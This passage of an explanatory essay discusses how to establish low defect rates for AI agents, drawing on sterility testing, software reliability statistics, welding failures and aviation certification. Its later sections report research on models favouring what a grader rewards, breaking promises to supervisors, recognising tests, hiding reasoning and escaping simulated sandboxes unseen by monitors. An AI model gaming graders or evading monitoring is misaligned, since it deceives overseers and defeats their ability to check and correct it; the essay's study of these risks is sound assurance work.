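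The conditions are strict. According to PIC/S's *Guidance on Parametric Release* (2001), written for medicines inspectors, a completely new product is unlikely to be eligible, because inspectors want to see a period of good sterility tests first. The maker must revalidate the process at least once a year, and regulators can withdraw their approval. Under the European guideline, two independent systems check each sterilisation record, and a batch whose record fails can't be released on the basis of a passed sterility test.

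The PIC/S guidance also mentions the opposing view, that the sterility test is the last chance to catch a failure. Handling the product during the test has sometimes revealed other faults, such as leaks, so makers who drop the test need another way to find them. *Parametric Release of Moist Heat Sterilized Products* (Sadowski and Langille, 2022) argues for wider use of parametric release and uses a case involving irradiated anthrax spores to illustrate the danger of relying on sterility tests. Sadowski works for Baxter, a large healthcare manufacturer, but that doesn't affect the statistical argument.

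An agent's logs can similarly show whether the approved model, prompt and tests were used, so checking them catches departures from the qualified procedure. But no known law connects those conditions to a defect rate in the way that temperature and time determine how many microbes survive. Even a log that shows no departures therefore can't support a claim that an agent's defect rate is one in a million.

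### Why testing can't establish ultra-high software reliability

Software engineers had the same problem long before AI agents. Civil aircraft rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

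In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

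Engineers had hoped to avoid this by fixing each bug they found and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on six experimental programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six stages of bug removal. The trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because testing so rarely triggers the later bugs.

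Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

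A test can easily miss this kind of dependence. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and some pair of them fails together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300. Someone using several AI reviewers could make the same mistake.

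Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. This may help with the many agents that could run test tasks much faster than real work arrives, but someone still has to decide whether each answer is right. In a follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, which makes the trustworthiness of the system that judges the answers a more important source of doubt.

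### What prior evidence can add

A clean test is weak evidence for someone who starts with no information about the system. Littlewood and Strigini show that if such a person sees a program run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have the same 50% confidence in the next billion hours, someone would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

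Engineers may know beforehand how carefully a team built the software, or how well it worked elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of evidence but doubt that it is usually strong enough. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%. Even that estimate assumes the new system is similar to the others.

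Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use such evidence without claiming more than they know. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that in the conservative version, assessors specify only the parts of the prior that evidence supports. They then calculate the worst result that any prior consistent with those parts could give.

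Suppose a program has handled 1,000 inputs correctly, and the assessor has good evidence for a 90% chance that it has no faults at all. Even under the worst assumptions about the other 10%, the chance that it handles the next 1,000 inputs correctly is at least 97.4%. An assessor with no prior information would put that chance at 50%. But most of the assurance comes from the prior evidence, since the assessor could have claimed at least 90% before running any test.

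A single failure invalidates this argument because it shows that the program isn't perfect. The assessor has stated no belief about how bad an imperfect program might be, so the worst-case probability drops to zero. To avoid this, the assessor also needs evidence that the failure rate is very low even if the program has faults.

The conservative method requires many more failure-free inputs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) compared it with a standard prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. With the standard prior, 4,602 inputs without a failure support a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. When the assessor specified only parts of that prior, the same claim required about 39,000 to 47,000 failure-free inputs, depending on which parts. Two claims about longer future runs required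 up to about 52,000. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of ultra-high reliability still depend heavily on strong prior beliefs, which somebody has to justify.

A careful analysis might justify believing that a short program that converts dates has a 90% chance of having no faults. The same belief seems much harder to justify for an AI agent that handles open-ended requests.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that their basic message was still valid, but they denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is practical.

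### Forecasting rare failures in language models

AI researchers have tried to get more information out of each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query was to produce a bad response, instead of recording only whether one response was bad. A query that looks safe after one try may produce a bad response once in 10,000 tries.

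Their method estimates how this probability grows for the riskiest queries as the number of queries rises. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a fall of one third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest query |
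|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten riskiest queries in each test set. They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with results for up to 90,000 other queries.

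The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts about 90,000 queries based on 900. But some forecasts were far off, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries.

Most of those tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled full responses and looked for key information in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

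They also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error for the riskiest prompt was 5 percentage points. When no prompt in the test set had made the model prefer the bad action, which is when a forecast is most useful, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

These results make the method useful as an early warning but too imprecise to certify a defect rate. Jones and colleagues studied increases of at most a thousandfold. Their queries also always came from the same source as those in the test, whereas real users may change what they ask and attackers certainly will.

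The billing company could adapt the idea by running each of 1,000 past requests 100 times and counting how often the result was wrong. It would need an automatic check, because no engineer could judge 100,000 results. The forecast would cover only defects that the check can recognise.

### How consistent the best models are

Ordinary test scores can make a model look more dependable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

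The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

GPT-6.2 Astra tended to get the same few questions wrong every time. As a result, it answered a question correctly 16 times in a row more often than the about 70% expected if each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong. Testers therefore learn less from repeating a task than from trying a new one.

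Slightly different tasks can still give different results. When one of the top 12 models made an error in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time. Handling three kinds of refund request without error is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle a fourth kind correctly. Models from different companies again shared errors. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

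These scores are not defect rates for agents. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the models would do better on a random selection of easy questions. The models answered in one turn without tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little for billing code. Individual human raters got 91% of the original questions right, and nobody tested them on all four variants. Still, the results show that we can't assume a defect rate of 0.01% just because a task looks simple.

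### Sampling where the risk is

Experts find rare defects faster if they know which outputs are most likely to have them. Suppose that, of the 100 defects among 100,000 outputs, 80 are in the 2,000 outputs that involve refunds. If experts recognize every defect they examine, they will find an average of one in a random sample of 1,000 outputs and 40 in a random sample of 1,000 refund outputs.

This is a good way to find defects to fix, but it provides little information about the other outputs. Suppose the company checks 500 refund outputs and 500 others. It will find about 20 defects among the refunds, which correctly suggests about 80 in that group. It will probably find none among the others, but at 95% confidence, there could still be nearly 600 defects in the 98,000 outputs outside the refund group. If the company is wrong about refunds and all 100 defects are elsewhere, checking only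 refunds will find none of them.

People's sense of which tasks are hard may be a poor guide to where an agent will make mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to get right the kinds of question that people most often got wrong. For example, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, and found it easy to count objects, which models struggled with. An engineer who checks the changes that look hardest might therefore be checking the agent's best work.

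Researchers can also use software to search for inputs that make a model fail. Jones and colleagues warn that these searches can miss failures if they explore the wrong kind of input or get stuck before finding the worst cases. They can also find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice. A sensible company would use past incidents and automatic searches to choose most of its targeted checks, but also check a random sample of all work to catch failures it did not expect.

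### When one defect is too many

A defect rate that is low for one company can mean regular failures across all users of an agent. At one defect per million changes, the billing company, which makes 12,000 changes a year, has about a 1.2% chance of a defect each year. If 1,000 similar companies use the same agent, they will have about 12 defects a year in total.

Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how much damage a defect could do. If reviewing a change costs $50 and a defect could cost $10 million, the break-even rate under Deming's rule is one defect in 200,000 changes, and full inspection is worthwhile above that rate. If the company wanted 95% confidence that the agent was below it before it stopped inspecting every change, experts would have to judge about 600,000 outputs and find no defects. That would cost $30 million, three times what one defect could cost.

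The rule also treats a 1-in-200,000 chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $50. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb a $10 million loss, but not for one that would go bankrupt.

Reducing the possible damage is often easier than proving that the defect rate is tiny. If the company limits the agent's access so that no defect can cost more than $10,000, the break-even rate rises to 0.5%. Showing that the defect rate is below that takes 598 clean outputs and about $30,000. The limit has to work even when the agent is wrong, so it should be in the payment system, not in the agent's instructions. It also has to apply to total losses, because a thousand wrong refunds of $10,000 each would cost $10 million.

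## What happens when defects are hidden

The calculations for rare defects assume that an expert examining a defective output has a good chance of seeing the defect. For a hidden defect, that chance is close to zero, however common the defect is. Welding has well-documented cases of hidden defects with four causes: tests that left out an important property, cracks that formed after the inspection, welders who did not follow the procedure, and a faulty step that left no mark on the finished weld. AI agents can produce hidden defects in the same four ways.

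### Tests that leave out an important property

In January 1994, the Northridge earthquake shook Los Angeles, where many buildings had steel moment frames. In these frames, welds join the beams rigidly to the columns. Engineers expected the steel to bend in a severe earthquake without breaking, but many of the joints cracked. Ceilings and fireproofing hid the damage, so people found some of it by accident. STRUCTURE magazine's *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* recounts that an engineer inspecting Santa Clarita City Hall opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head.

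The builders had used an approved design. Designers had routinely specified this type of joint since 1970, and the Uniform Building Code prescribed it for earthquake resistance from 1985 to 1994, according to the *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*. SAC Joint Venture, a group of engineering organisations, published the report as part of an investigation paid for by the US government's emergency agency.

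Toughness, the resistance to sudden fracture that an impact test measures, is probably part of the explanation. Building codes at the time set no minimum toughness for the weld metal in these joints. *Fractured welds stir not debate*, an article about the dispute that followed, reports that the failed joints it covers all used the weld material E70T-4. The material's manufacturer blamed poor workmanship. Critics replied that its toughness was so low that a minor flaw could start a fracture under an earthquake's repeated loads.

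Workmanship can't be the whole explanation. SAC Joint Venture's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance* reports that later laboratory tests showed joints could fracture without any flaw in the weld. Finding every flaw would therefore not have prevented every fracture.

The loading also mattered, because a standard tensile test pulls a small specimen once until it breaks, while an earthquake bends a full-size joint back and forth. None of the engineers whom SAC Joint Venture interviewed had expected brittle failures. A few admitted afterwards that they had been sceptical about the joint but felt they had no basis for rejecting the code's assumption. More reviewers with the same training would probably have approved the designs too.

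Inspection may have failed as well. About half of the weld damage reported after the earthquake consisted only of cracks that inspectors had found with ultrasound at the root, the deepest part of the weld. In *Changing Perceptions of the Extent of Damage to Welded Steel Moment Frames*, Paret and Attalla found that these root flaws did not occur in the same places as the other fractures, which they took as strong evidence that shaking had not caused them. If they are right, many of the flaws had probably been there since construction, and the original inspectors had missed or accepted them.

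Modern procedure tests still depend on someone choosing the right property to test. Under ISO 15614-1, for example, the service conditions can be a reason for an impact test and, according to a note, for more testing than the standard specifies. Someone therefore has to know the conditions in which the joint will be used.

The same thing can happen to the billing company. Its agent speeds up the invoice page by storing a second copy of each customer's details. Every test passes and the invoices are correct. But the company's privacy policy requires it to delete the data of customers who leave, and its deletion program deletes only the original. The policy wasn't included in the task or the tests, so a reviewer who compares the change with the task will approve it.

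In this example, the company had written the requirement down somewhere. If nobody had, the change would not count as defective under a definition based on stated requirements, and the defect rate would look excellent even though customers had reason to complain.

### Defects that appear after the inspection

Moisture, rust or grease can put hydrogen into molten steel, and the hydrogen can crack some welds hours or days after they cool. This is why ISO requires a delay before non-destructive testing in some procedure tests, although the clause doesn't state how long.

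Better equipment can't find a crack that hasn't formed yet. Until it forms, the inspector can only wait or check the conditions that lead to cracking, such as the preheat temperature.

Some delayed software defects are different because the fault is there from the start. The Firecrawl bug, which stayed in the program for 42 days, was an undefined variable that a careful reader could have spotted on the first day. Similarly, a billing change that miscalculates interest on 29 February may do no harm for years, but a reviewer could find the error immediately by testing that date.

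Other changes become defective only when something around them changes. Suppose the agent copies the refund rule into five parts of the program, and all five copies are correct. A year later the rule changes, and an engineer updates only four of the copies. A reviewer of the original change would have found no wrong result, only a design that made a later mistake likely. Such a flaw is closer to hydrogen in a weld, and checking outputs against current requirements won't reveal it.

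### Production that differs from the test

In September 2024, Newport News Shipbuilding, which builds US aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, announced that some of its welders had knowingly broken welding procedures. In *Serious and Disappointing News to Share*, Jennifer Boykin, the shipyard's president, told employees that the company learned of the problem because people reported themselves or called its hotline. She did not credit weld inspection with the discovery.

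In a letter to Congress, Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro identified an aircraft carrier and two submarines already in service as affected by faulty welds, and said the Navy was examining welds on 23 other ships under construction or in maintenance (Air Force Times, *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work*, 2024). The Navy's engineers had judged the three ships safe to operate because the welds were not on parts that affected safety. The shipyard's owner said it had found no malicious intent, and the Justice Department was investigating.

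By December 2024, the shipyard had finished its own investigation. Fabey's *Shipbuilders, US Navy to assess amount of rework needed* reports Boykin's conclusion that about two dozen of 1,700 welders had skipped preheating or cut it short. The shipyard and the Navy had agreed on a way to assess how many welds needed repair, and Boykin expected some would. In August 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Ford (CVN-78) Class Aircraft Carrier Program* still listed the faulty welds as an oversight issue for Congress.

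Preheating makes delayed cracking less likely, so skipping it can create a defect that an early inspection misses. Preheating also leaves no visible sign of the temperature the steel reached. A welder can preheat properly to pass the qualification test, then skip the step on an ordinary day. More frequent tests might not have caught this, because a welder who knows an examiner is watching has good reason to preheat. The shipyard responded in part by increasing its monitoring of whether welders follow procedures (Boykin, in *Welder Update*).

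#### Models that favour what the grader rewards

An AI agent can also behave differently in a test, even without a welder's wish to save time. Developers train a model partly by having an automatic grader score its work, and the model may learn to produce whatever the grader rewards instead of what the developers intended. As long as the two coincide, nobody can tell from the model's outputs which one it has learned.

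Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

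They did this with an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so chance can't explain the gap. Højmark and colleagues also planted beliefs about harmless matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models again became more likely to side with the grader during training.

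These versions of o3, a model from 2025, had no safety training and were never released, and the beliefs were artificial. The results show that this kind of training can make a model depend more on its grader, but not how often a commercial agent behaves this way.

Højmark and colleagues review evidence about newer models from several developers and testers. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled runs, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

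Models can also recognise tests of this tendency. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's wishes and a user's as a test and sided with the user. Højmark and colleagues selected that example by hand, so it doesn't show how often models recognise such tests. Test recognition is one of their reasons for changing models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

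The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This finding doesn't measure how much worse a company's own agent works when it doesn't expect a check.

#### What a passed test is worth

Test recognition weakens the evidence from a clean trial. Suppose the billing company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent works carefully only when it recognises a test. Such an agent makes no errors on the tasks it recognises and has a 5% defect rate on all others. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the only alternative is an agent that never makes errors. The company runs 59 test tasks, and experts find no defects:

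| Share of test tasks the agent recognises | Chance that the unreliable agent passes | Chance, after a pass, that the company has the unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 22% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 74% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

If the agent recognises every test task, the company learns nothing about the agent's reliability from the trial, whether it runs 59 tasks or 5,900.

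Trials are still good evidence about honest mistakes, because a model that lacks the ability to avoid an error can't avoid it in a trial either. A model that tries to please a grader may also do excellent work when the grader checks the right things. Problems arise when there is no grader or when the grader checks only part of what customers need.

### A wrong step behind a sound-looking result

After welding large nuclear components, manufacturers heat the joints to several hundred degrees for several hours to relieve stresses in the metal. In 2019, the French manufacturer Framatome discovered that its process had not kept the temperature within the required range all the way around the welds. ASN's *Manufacturing deviation at Framatome stress-relieving heat treatment of welds* (2019), a notice from France's nuclear regulator, explains that this could leave too much stress in the joint or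 alter the properties of the metal.

The first count included 18 steam generators on operating reactors. Further investigation raised the total to 177 of the 192 steam generators in the reactors of EDF, the French electricity company (ASN). A finished weld doesn't show what temperature it reached. The same faulty method had produced nearly all of the welds, so none would have looked unusual beside its neighbours.

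ASN blamed mainly the "inappropriate qualification" of the heating process. Qualification failed to find the defect and also approved the process that produced it, so every weld made by carefully following that process could have the same problem.

The welds may still have been strong. EDF used full-scale models, material samples and computer simulations to argue that the equipment was still sound, and ASN allowed the reactors to keep running. But EDF had to produce this evidence years after some of the welding was done, and it had to check the affected welds whenever a reactor shut down for maintenance.

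An agent can likewise reach a correct answer by a faulty method. Suppose it prepares a monthly statement, counts one $300 fee twice and leaves out another. The total matches the company's accounts, so a reviewer who checks only the total approves the statement. If the agent repeats both errors next month, when the fees are $300 and $450, the total will be wrong.

Højmark and colleagues mention a real system that was trained to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Such a system can give many correct answers as long as the patients come from the same hospitals. Reviewers who check only the diagnoses would have little reason to suspect a problem until the system moves to a new hospital.

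Whether a wrong step makes an output defective depends on the requirement. For the nuclear welds, the temperature range was itself a requirement. For a single monthly statement, the company may care only about the total. But if it uses correct totals as evidence that it can trust the agent next month, it also needs to know how the agent got them.

### Why larger samples don't help

After n inspections without a defect, the rule of three limits the defect rate to about 3/n only if the inspectors notice every defect. With a detection probability of d, the limit becomes

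p ≤ 3 / (n·d)

This table gives the limits at 95% confidence when inspectors find nothing wrong:

| Detection probability | 299 inspections | 2,995 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | No limit | 10% |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

If inspectors have a 1% chance of detecting each defect, they would have to check about 30,000 outputs to support the same 1% limit as 299 perfect inspections. If they have no chance of detecting a defect, even inspecting every output doesn't help, because every defect escapes.

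A company can also mistake better results on ordinary defects for better quality overall. Suppose 3% of billing changes have ordinary defects and another 1% have hidden ones. Engineers improve the automatic tests until the ordinary defects disappear. The reviewers now find nothing, so the company might reasonably consider inspecting less, but 1% of changes still have hidden defects.

Planting defects copied from the company's own records won't correct this impression, because the records leave out hidden defects. Reducing hidden defects therefore requires other evidence, such as how the agent did the work, what happened to the work later, or the results of a much deeper examination.

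### Records of the steps

A reliable temperature record would show whether a welder preheated the steel, even though the finished weld doesn't. Software can also record which files an agent opened, which tools it used and which tests it ran. If a research summary cites a paper that the agent never opened, a reviewer will be able to see that from the record in seconds. The VITAL framework for pharmaceutical agents calls for testing intermediate steps as well as results.

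Inspection records are only as reliable as the people or machines that make them. In 2009, after a colleague complained, an inspector at Newport News admitted signing off welds without examining them. Defense Industry Daily's *NGC, GD Inspection Failures Call Ships Into Question* reports that he had been responsible for more than 10,000 welds on nine ships. About 10% of the submarine welds were in critical parts or the hull. In 2019, another former inspector at the shipyard pleaded guilty to making a false statement (DoD OIG, *Former NNS Inspector Plead Guilty to Falsely Certifying Welds*, 2019).

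The 2009 records were still useful. The shipyard tracked every weld, up to 300,000 on one submarine, so it could identify the ones this inspector had signed for. A company that discovers a fault in one version of its agent will want to find that version's outputs, and it can do so only if it recorded which version produced each one.

Automatic logs are harder to falsify than an inspector's signature, but they record what an agent did, not why. To find out why, people and monitoring systems often read the chain of thought, the text many models write as they work through a problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended this as a promising way to spot an intention to misbehave. They also warned that it misses some cases and may become less useful as developers change how they build models.

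Recent tests suggest that this is already happening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its researchers had expected.

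One of those properties is the need to write down intermediate steps. Phoenix reports that GPT-6 Astra, without visible working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a problem silently doesn't mean a model is hiding anything. But if models can also do billing work without visible reasoning, an agent could complete a fairly difficult change and leave a reviewer no reasoning to check.

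Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested the models only with explicit instructions, so the result is little evidence of how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Checking records of an agent's actions can also miss problems. AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what an agent can do) while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly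 all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

These tests concern deliberate attempts to avoid a monitor, which are probably much rarer in billing work than honest mistakes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. AISI treats the count of cheating in its own tests as a minimum, because its monitor may miss some attempts. A company should likewise treat the number of faults it finds in an agent's records as a minimum.

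### Checking again later

Inspecting work again later is the obvious way to catch defects that take time to appear. The billing company could choose 200 changes at random each quarter and re-examine them six months later, along with any complaints, repairs or later edits to the same code. EDF similarly rechecks its steam generator welds during reactor shutdowns.

Suppose 10 of the 200 changes each have a defect that is invisible at first and has a 20% chance of becoming visible in any month. On average, reviewers could see about half a defect after one week, two after one month, and about seven after six months.

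The company has to wait six months for this extra information. Customers are exposed to the defects during that time, and the agent may be running on a different model by the end of it. The results are still useful for repairing old work and for learning what kinds of defect appear late. Engineers can then write pre-release tests for those kinds of defect, such as one that calculates interest on 29 February.

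Even six months may be too short. The Northridge joints stood for up to 24 years before an earthquake loaded them severely enough to break them. The company has to create rare conditions like that itself, for example by running a copy of the billing system with a simulated refund law or a sudden rush of payments.

### Unannounced checks of production work

The best protection against test recognition is to judge real work. After the agent has completed its changes, the company selects some at random for experts to judge. The agent did each task for a real customer, before anyone had decided which ones to check, so there was no test for it to recognise.

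This would move the company towards the first row of the table on test recognition, where a clean result is strong evidence. Random selection also removes any doubt about whether test tasks resemble ordinary work. A company that needs to test an agent before release can get some of the benefit by using recent real requests, although the test environment may still look artificial.

A surprise check for missed preheating has to happen while the welder is working. An agent's work is easier to check afterwards, as long as the software records its steps automatically.

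Unannounced checks don't improve the inspection itself. If the agent has learned to write code that passes automatic tests, and the experts only rerun those tests, they will miss the same hidden defects. They need to check whether the code does what the customer wanted, using evidence that the agent's usual grader doesn't use.

### Deep audits of a few outputs

Technicians learn more from cutting up one test weld than from looking at the surface of many. A deep audit applies the same idea to an agent's output. An auditor might rebuild the result from the original documents, check each step, ask other departments what requirements apply, and run the code under unusual conditions.

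Suppose a deep audit takes 20 hours and finds 90% of the defects that ordinary reviewers can't see. With 1,000 hours, the company can audit 50 random outputs:

| Share of outputs with a hidden defect | Chance that 50 deep audits find at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 1% | 36% |

If the auditors find nothing, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6.5% of outputs have hidden defects. That limit is loose, but ordinary reviews would give a much looser one. The same 1,000 hours would cover 500 ordinary reviews of two hours each, and if those reviews catch 1% of hidden defects, 500 clean results would not rule out hidden defects in 60% of outputs.

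Deep audits can also show how much ordinary reviewers miss. If auditors examine 50 changes that reviewers had approved and find defects in two, the best estimate is that 4% of approved changes are defective. The true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%, so the company shouldn't rely on the exact figure. The two defects may be more useful than the estimate, because engineers can search all earlier work for others like them.

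The 90% detection rate is the weak point of the calculation. Auditors can share the assumptions of the people who designed the work, as the engineers did before Northridge, and people can only plant kinds of defects that someone has thought of. Including auditors with different backgrounds, such as an accountant or someone who handles customer complaints, therefore helps.

A thorough investigation can find problems that nobody was looking for. In 2021, while studying welds it had heated unevenly, Framatome discovered that the heat treatment could cause unexpectedly high stresses even when workers did it correctly (ASN). The regulator then asked EDF to analyse the risks for all its heat-treated welds, including those with no known fault.

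## Choosing and combining the three methods

Before a company stops checking an agent's outputs, it needs to know what evidence about the procedure would be enough to replace the checks. Aviation software, medical devices and legal document review all have rules for deciding this that a company could borrow.

### Aviation: qualify the tool or check its output

Aircraft makers use software tools to write and test the programs that run on aircraft. Under DO-178C, the main standard for such programs, engineers who use a tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step must either qualify the tool or verify its output.

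A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, lists both standards as an acceptable way to meet its rules, though not the only one. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on what the tool does and how dangerous a failure of the aircraft's software would be, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor):

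| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks software, and engineers use its results to justify dropping another step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks software and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

By these rules, an agent that wrote level A code would need TQL-1 if nobody verified the code. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, says that qualifying a tool at the strictest levels takes almost as much work as level A software itself. An AI reviewer would need only TQL-5, because it can miss errors but can't add any. It would need TQL-4 if engineers used its approvals to justify skipping some other check.

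The evidence needed to qualify a tool is mostly about what the tool is supposed to do. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors, lists the requirements for qualifying that program: a statement of its intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling anomalies, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes the program's capabilities may need to be qualified again. An agent would be harder to qualify, because nobody can write down in advance everything it should do with an open-ended request.

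A change to a qualified tool or its operating environment requires an impact analysis and sometimes requalification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says that the applicant has to prove that a new context is equivalent to the old one. It uses the same triggers, but only as an analogy, to decide when an AI system's governing documents are out of date. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) argues that DO-178C isn't adaptable enough for machine learning and proposes continuous performance checks for uses where failure would do little harm. Neither is an example of a regulator accepting an AI agent as a qualified tool, so a company that followed aviation practice today would verify the agent's output.

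*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. But certified software can meet its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software was following its specification when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

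### Medical devices: validate what nobody verifies

A company that seals sterile instruments in pouches can't test every seal, because the test pulls the pouch open. Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to validate any process whose output "cannot be or is not verified" afterwards and whose defects therefore appear only once the product is in use (quoted in BONEZONE's *Understanding Process Validation Requirements for Orthopedic Products*, 2022).

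The words "or is not" in the ISO standard matter for agents because a manufacturer that could check its output but chooses not to must still validate the process. The older US rule, which MasterControl quotes, applied when later inspection and testing could not fully verify the output. Since 2 February 2026, the US rule has incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 (FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024)). The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall, and had already stated in 1996 that manufacturers should not rely solely on inspection and testing.

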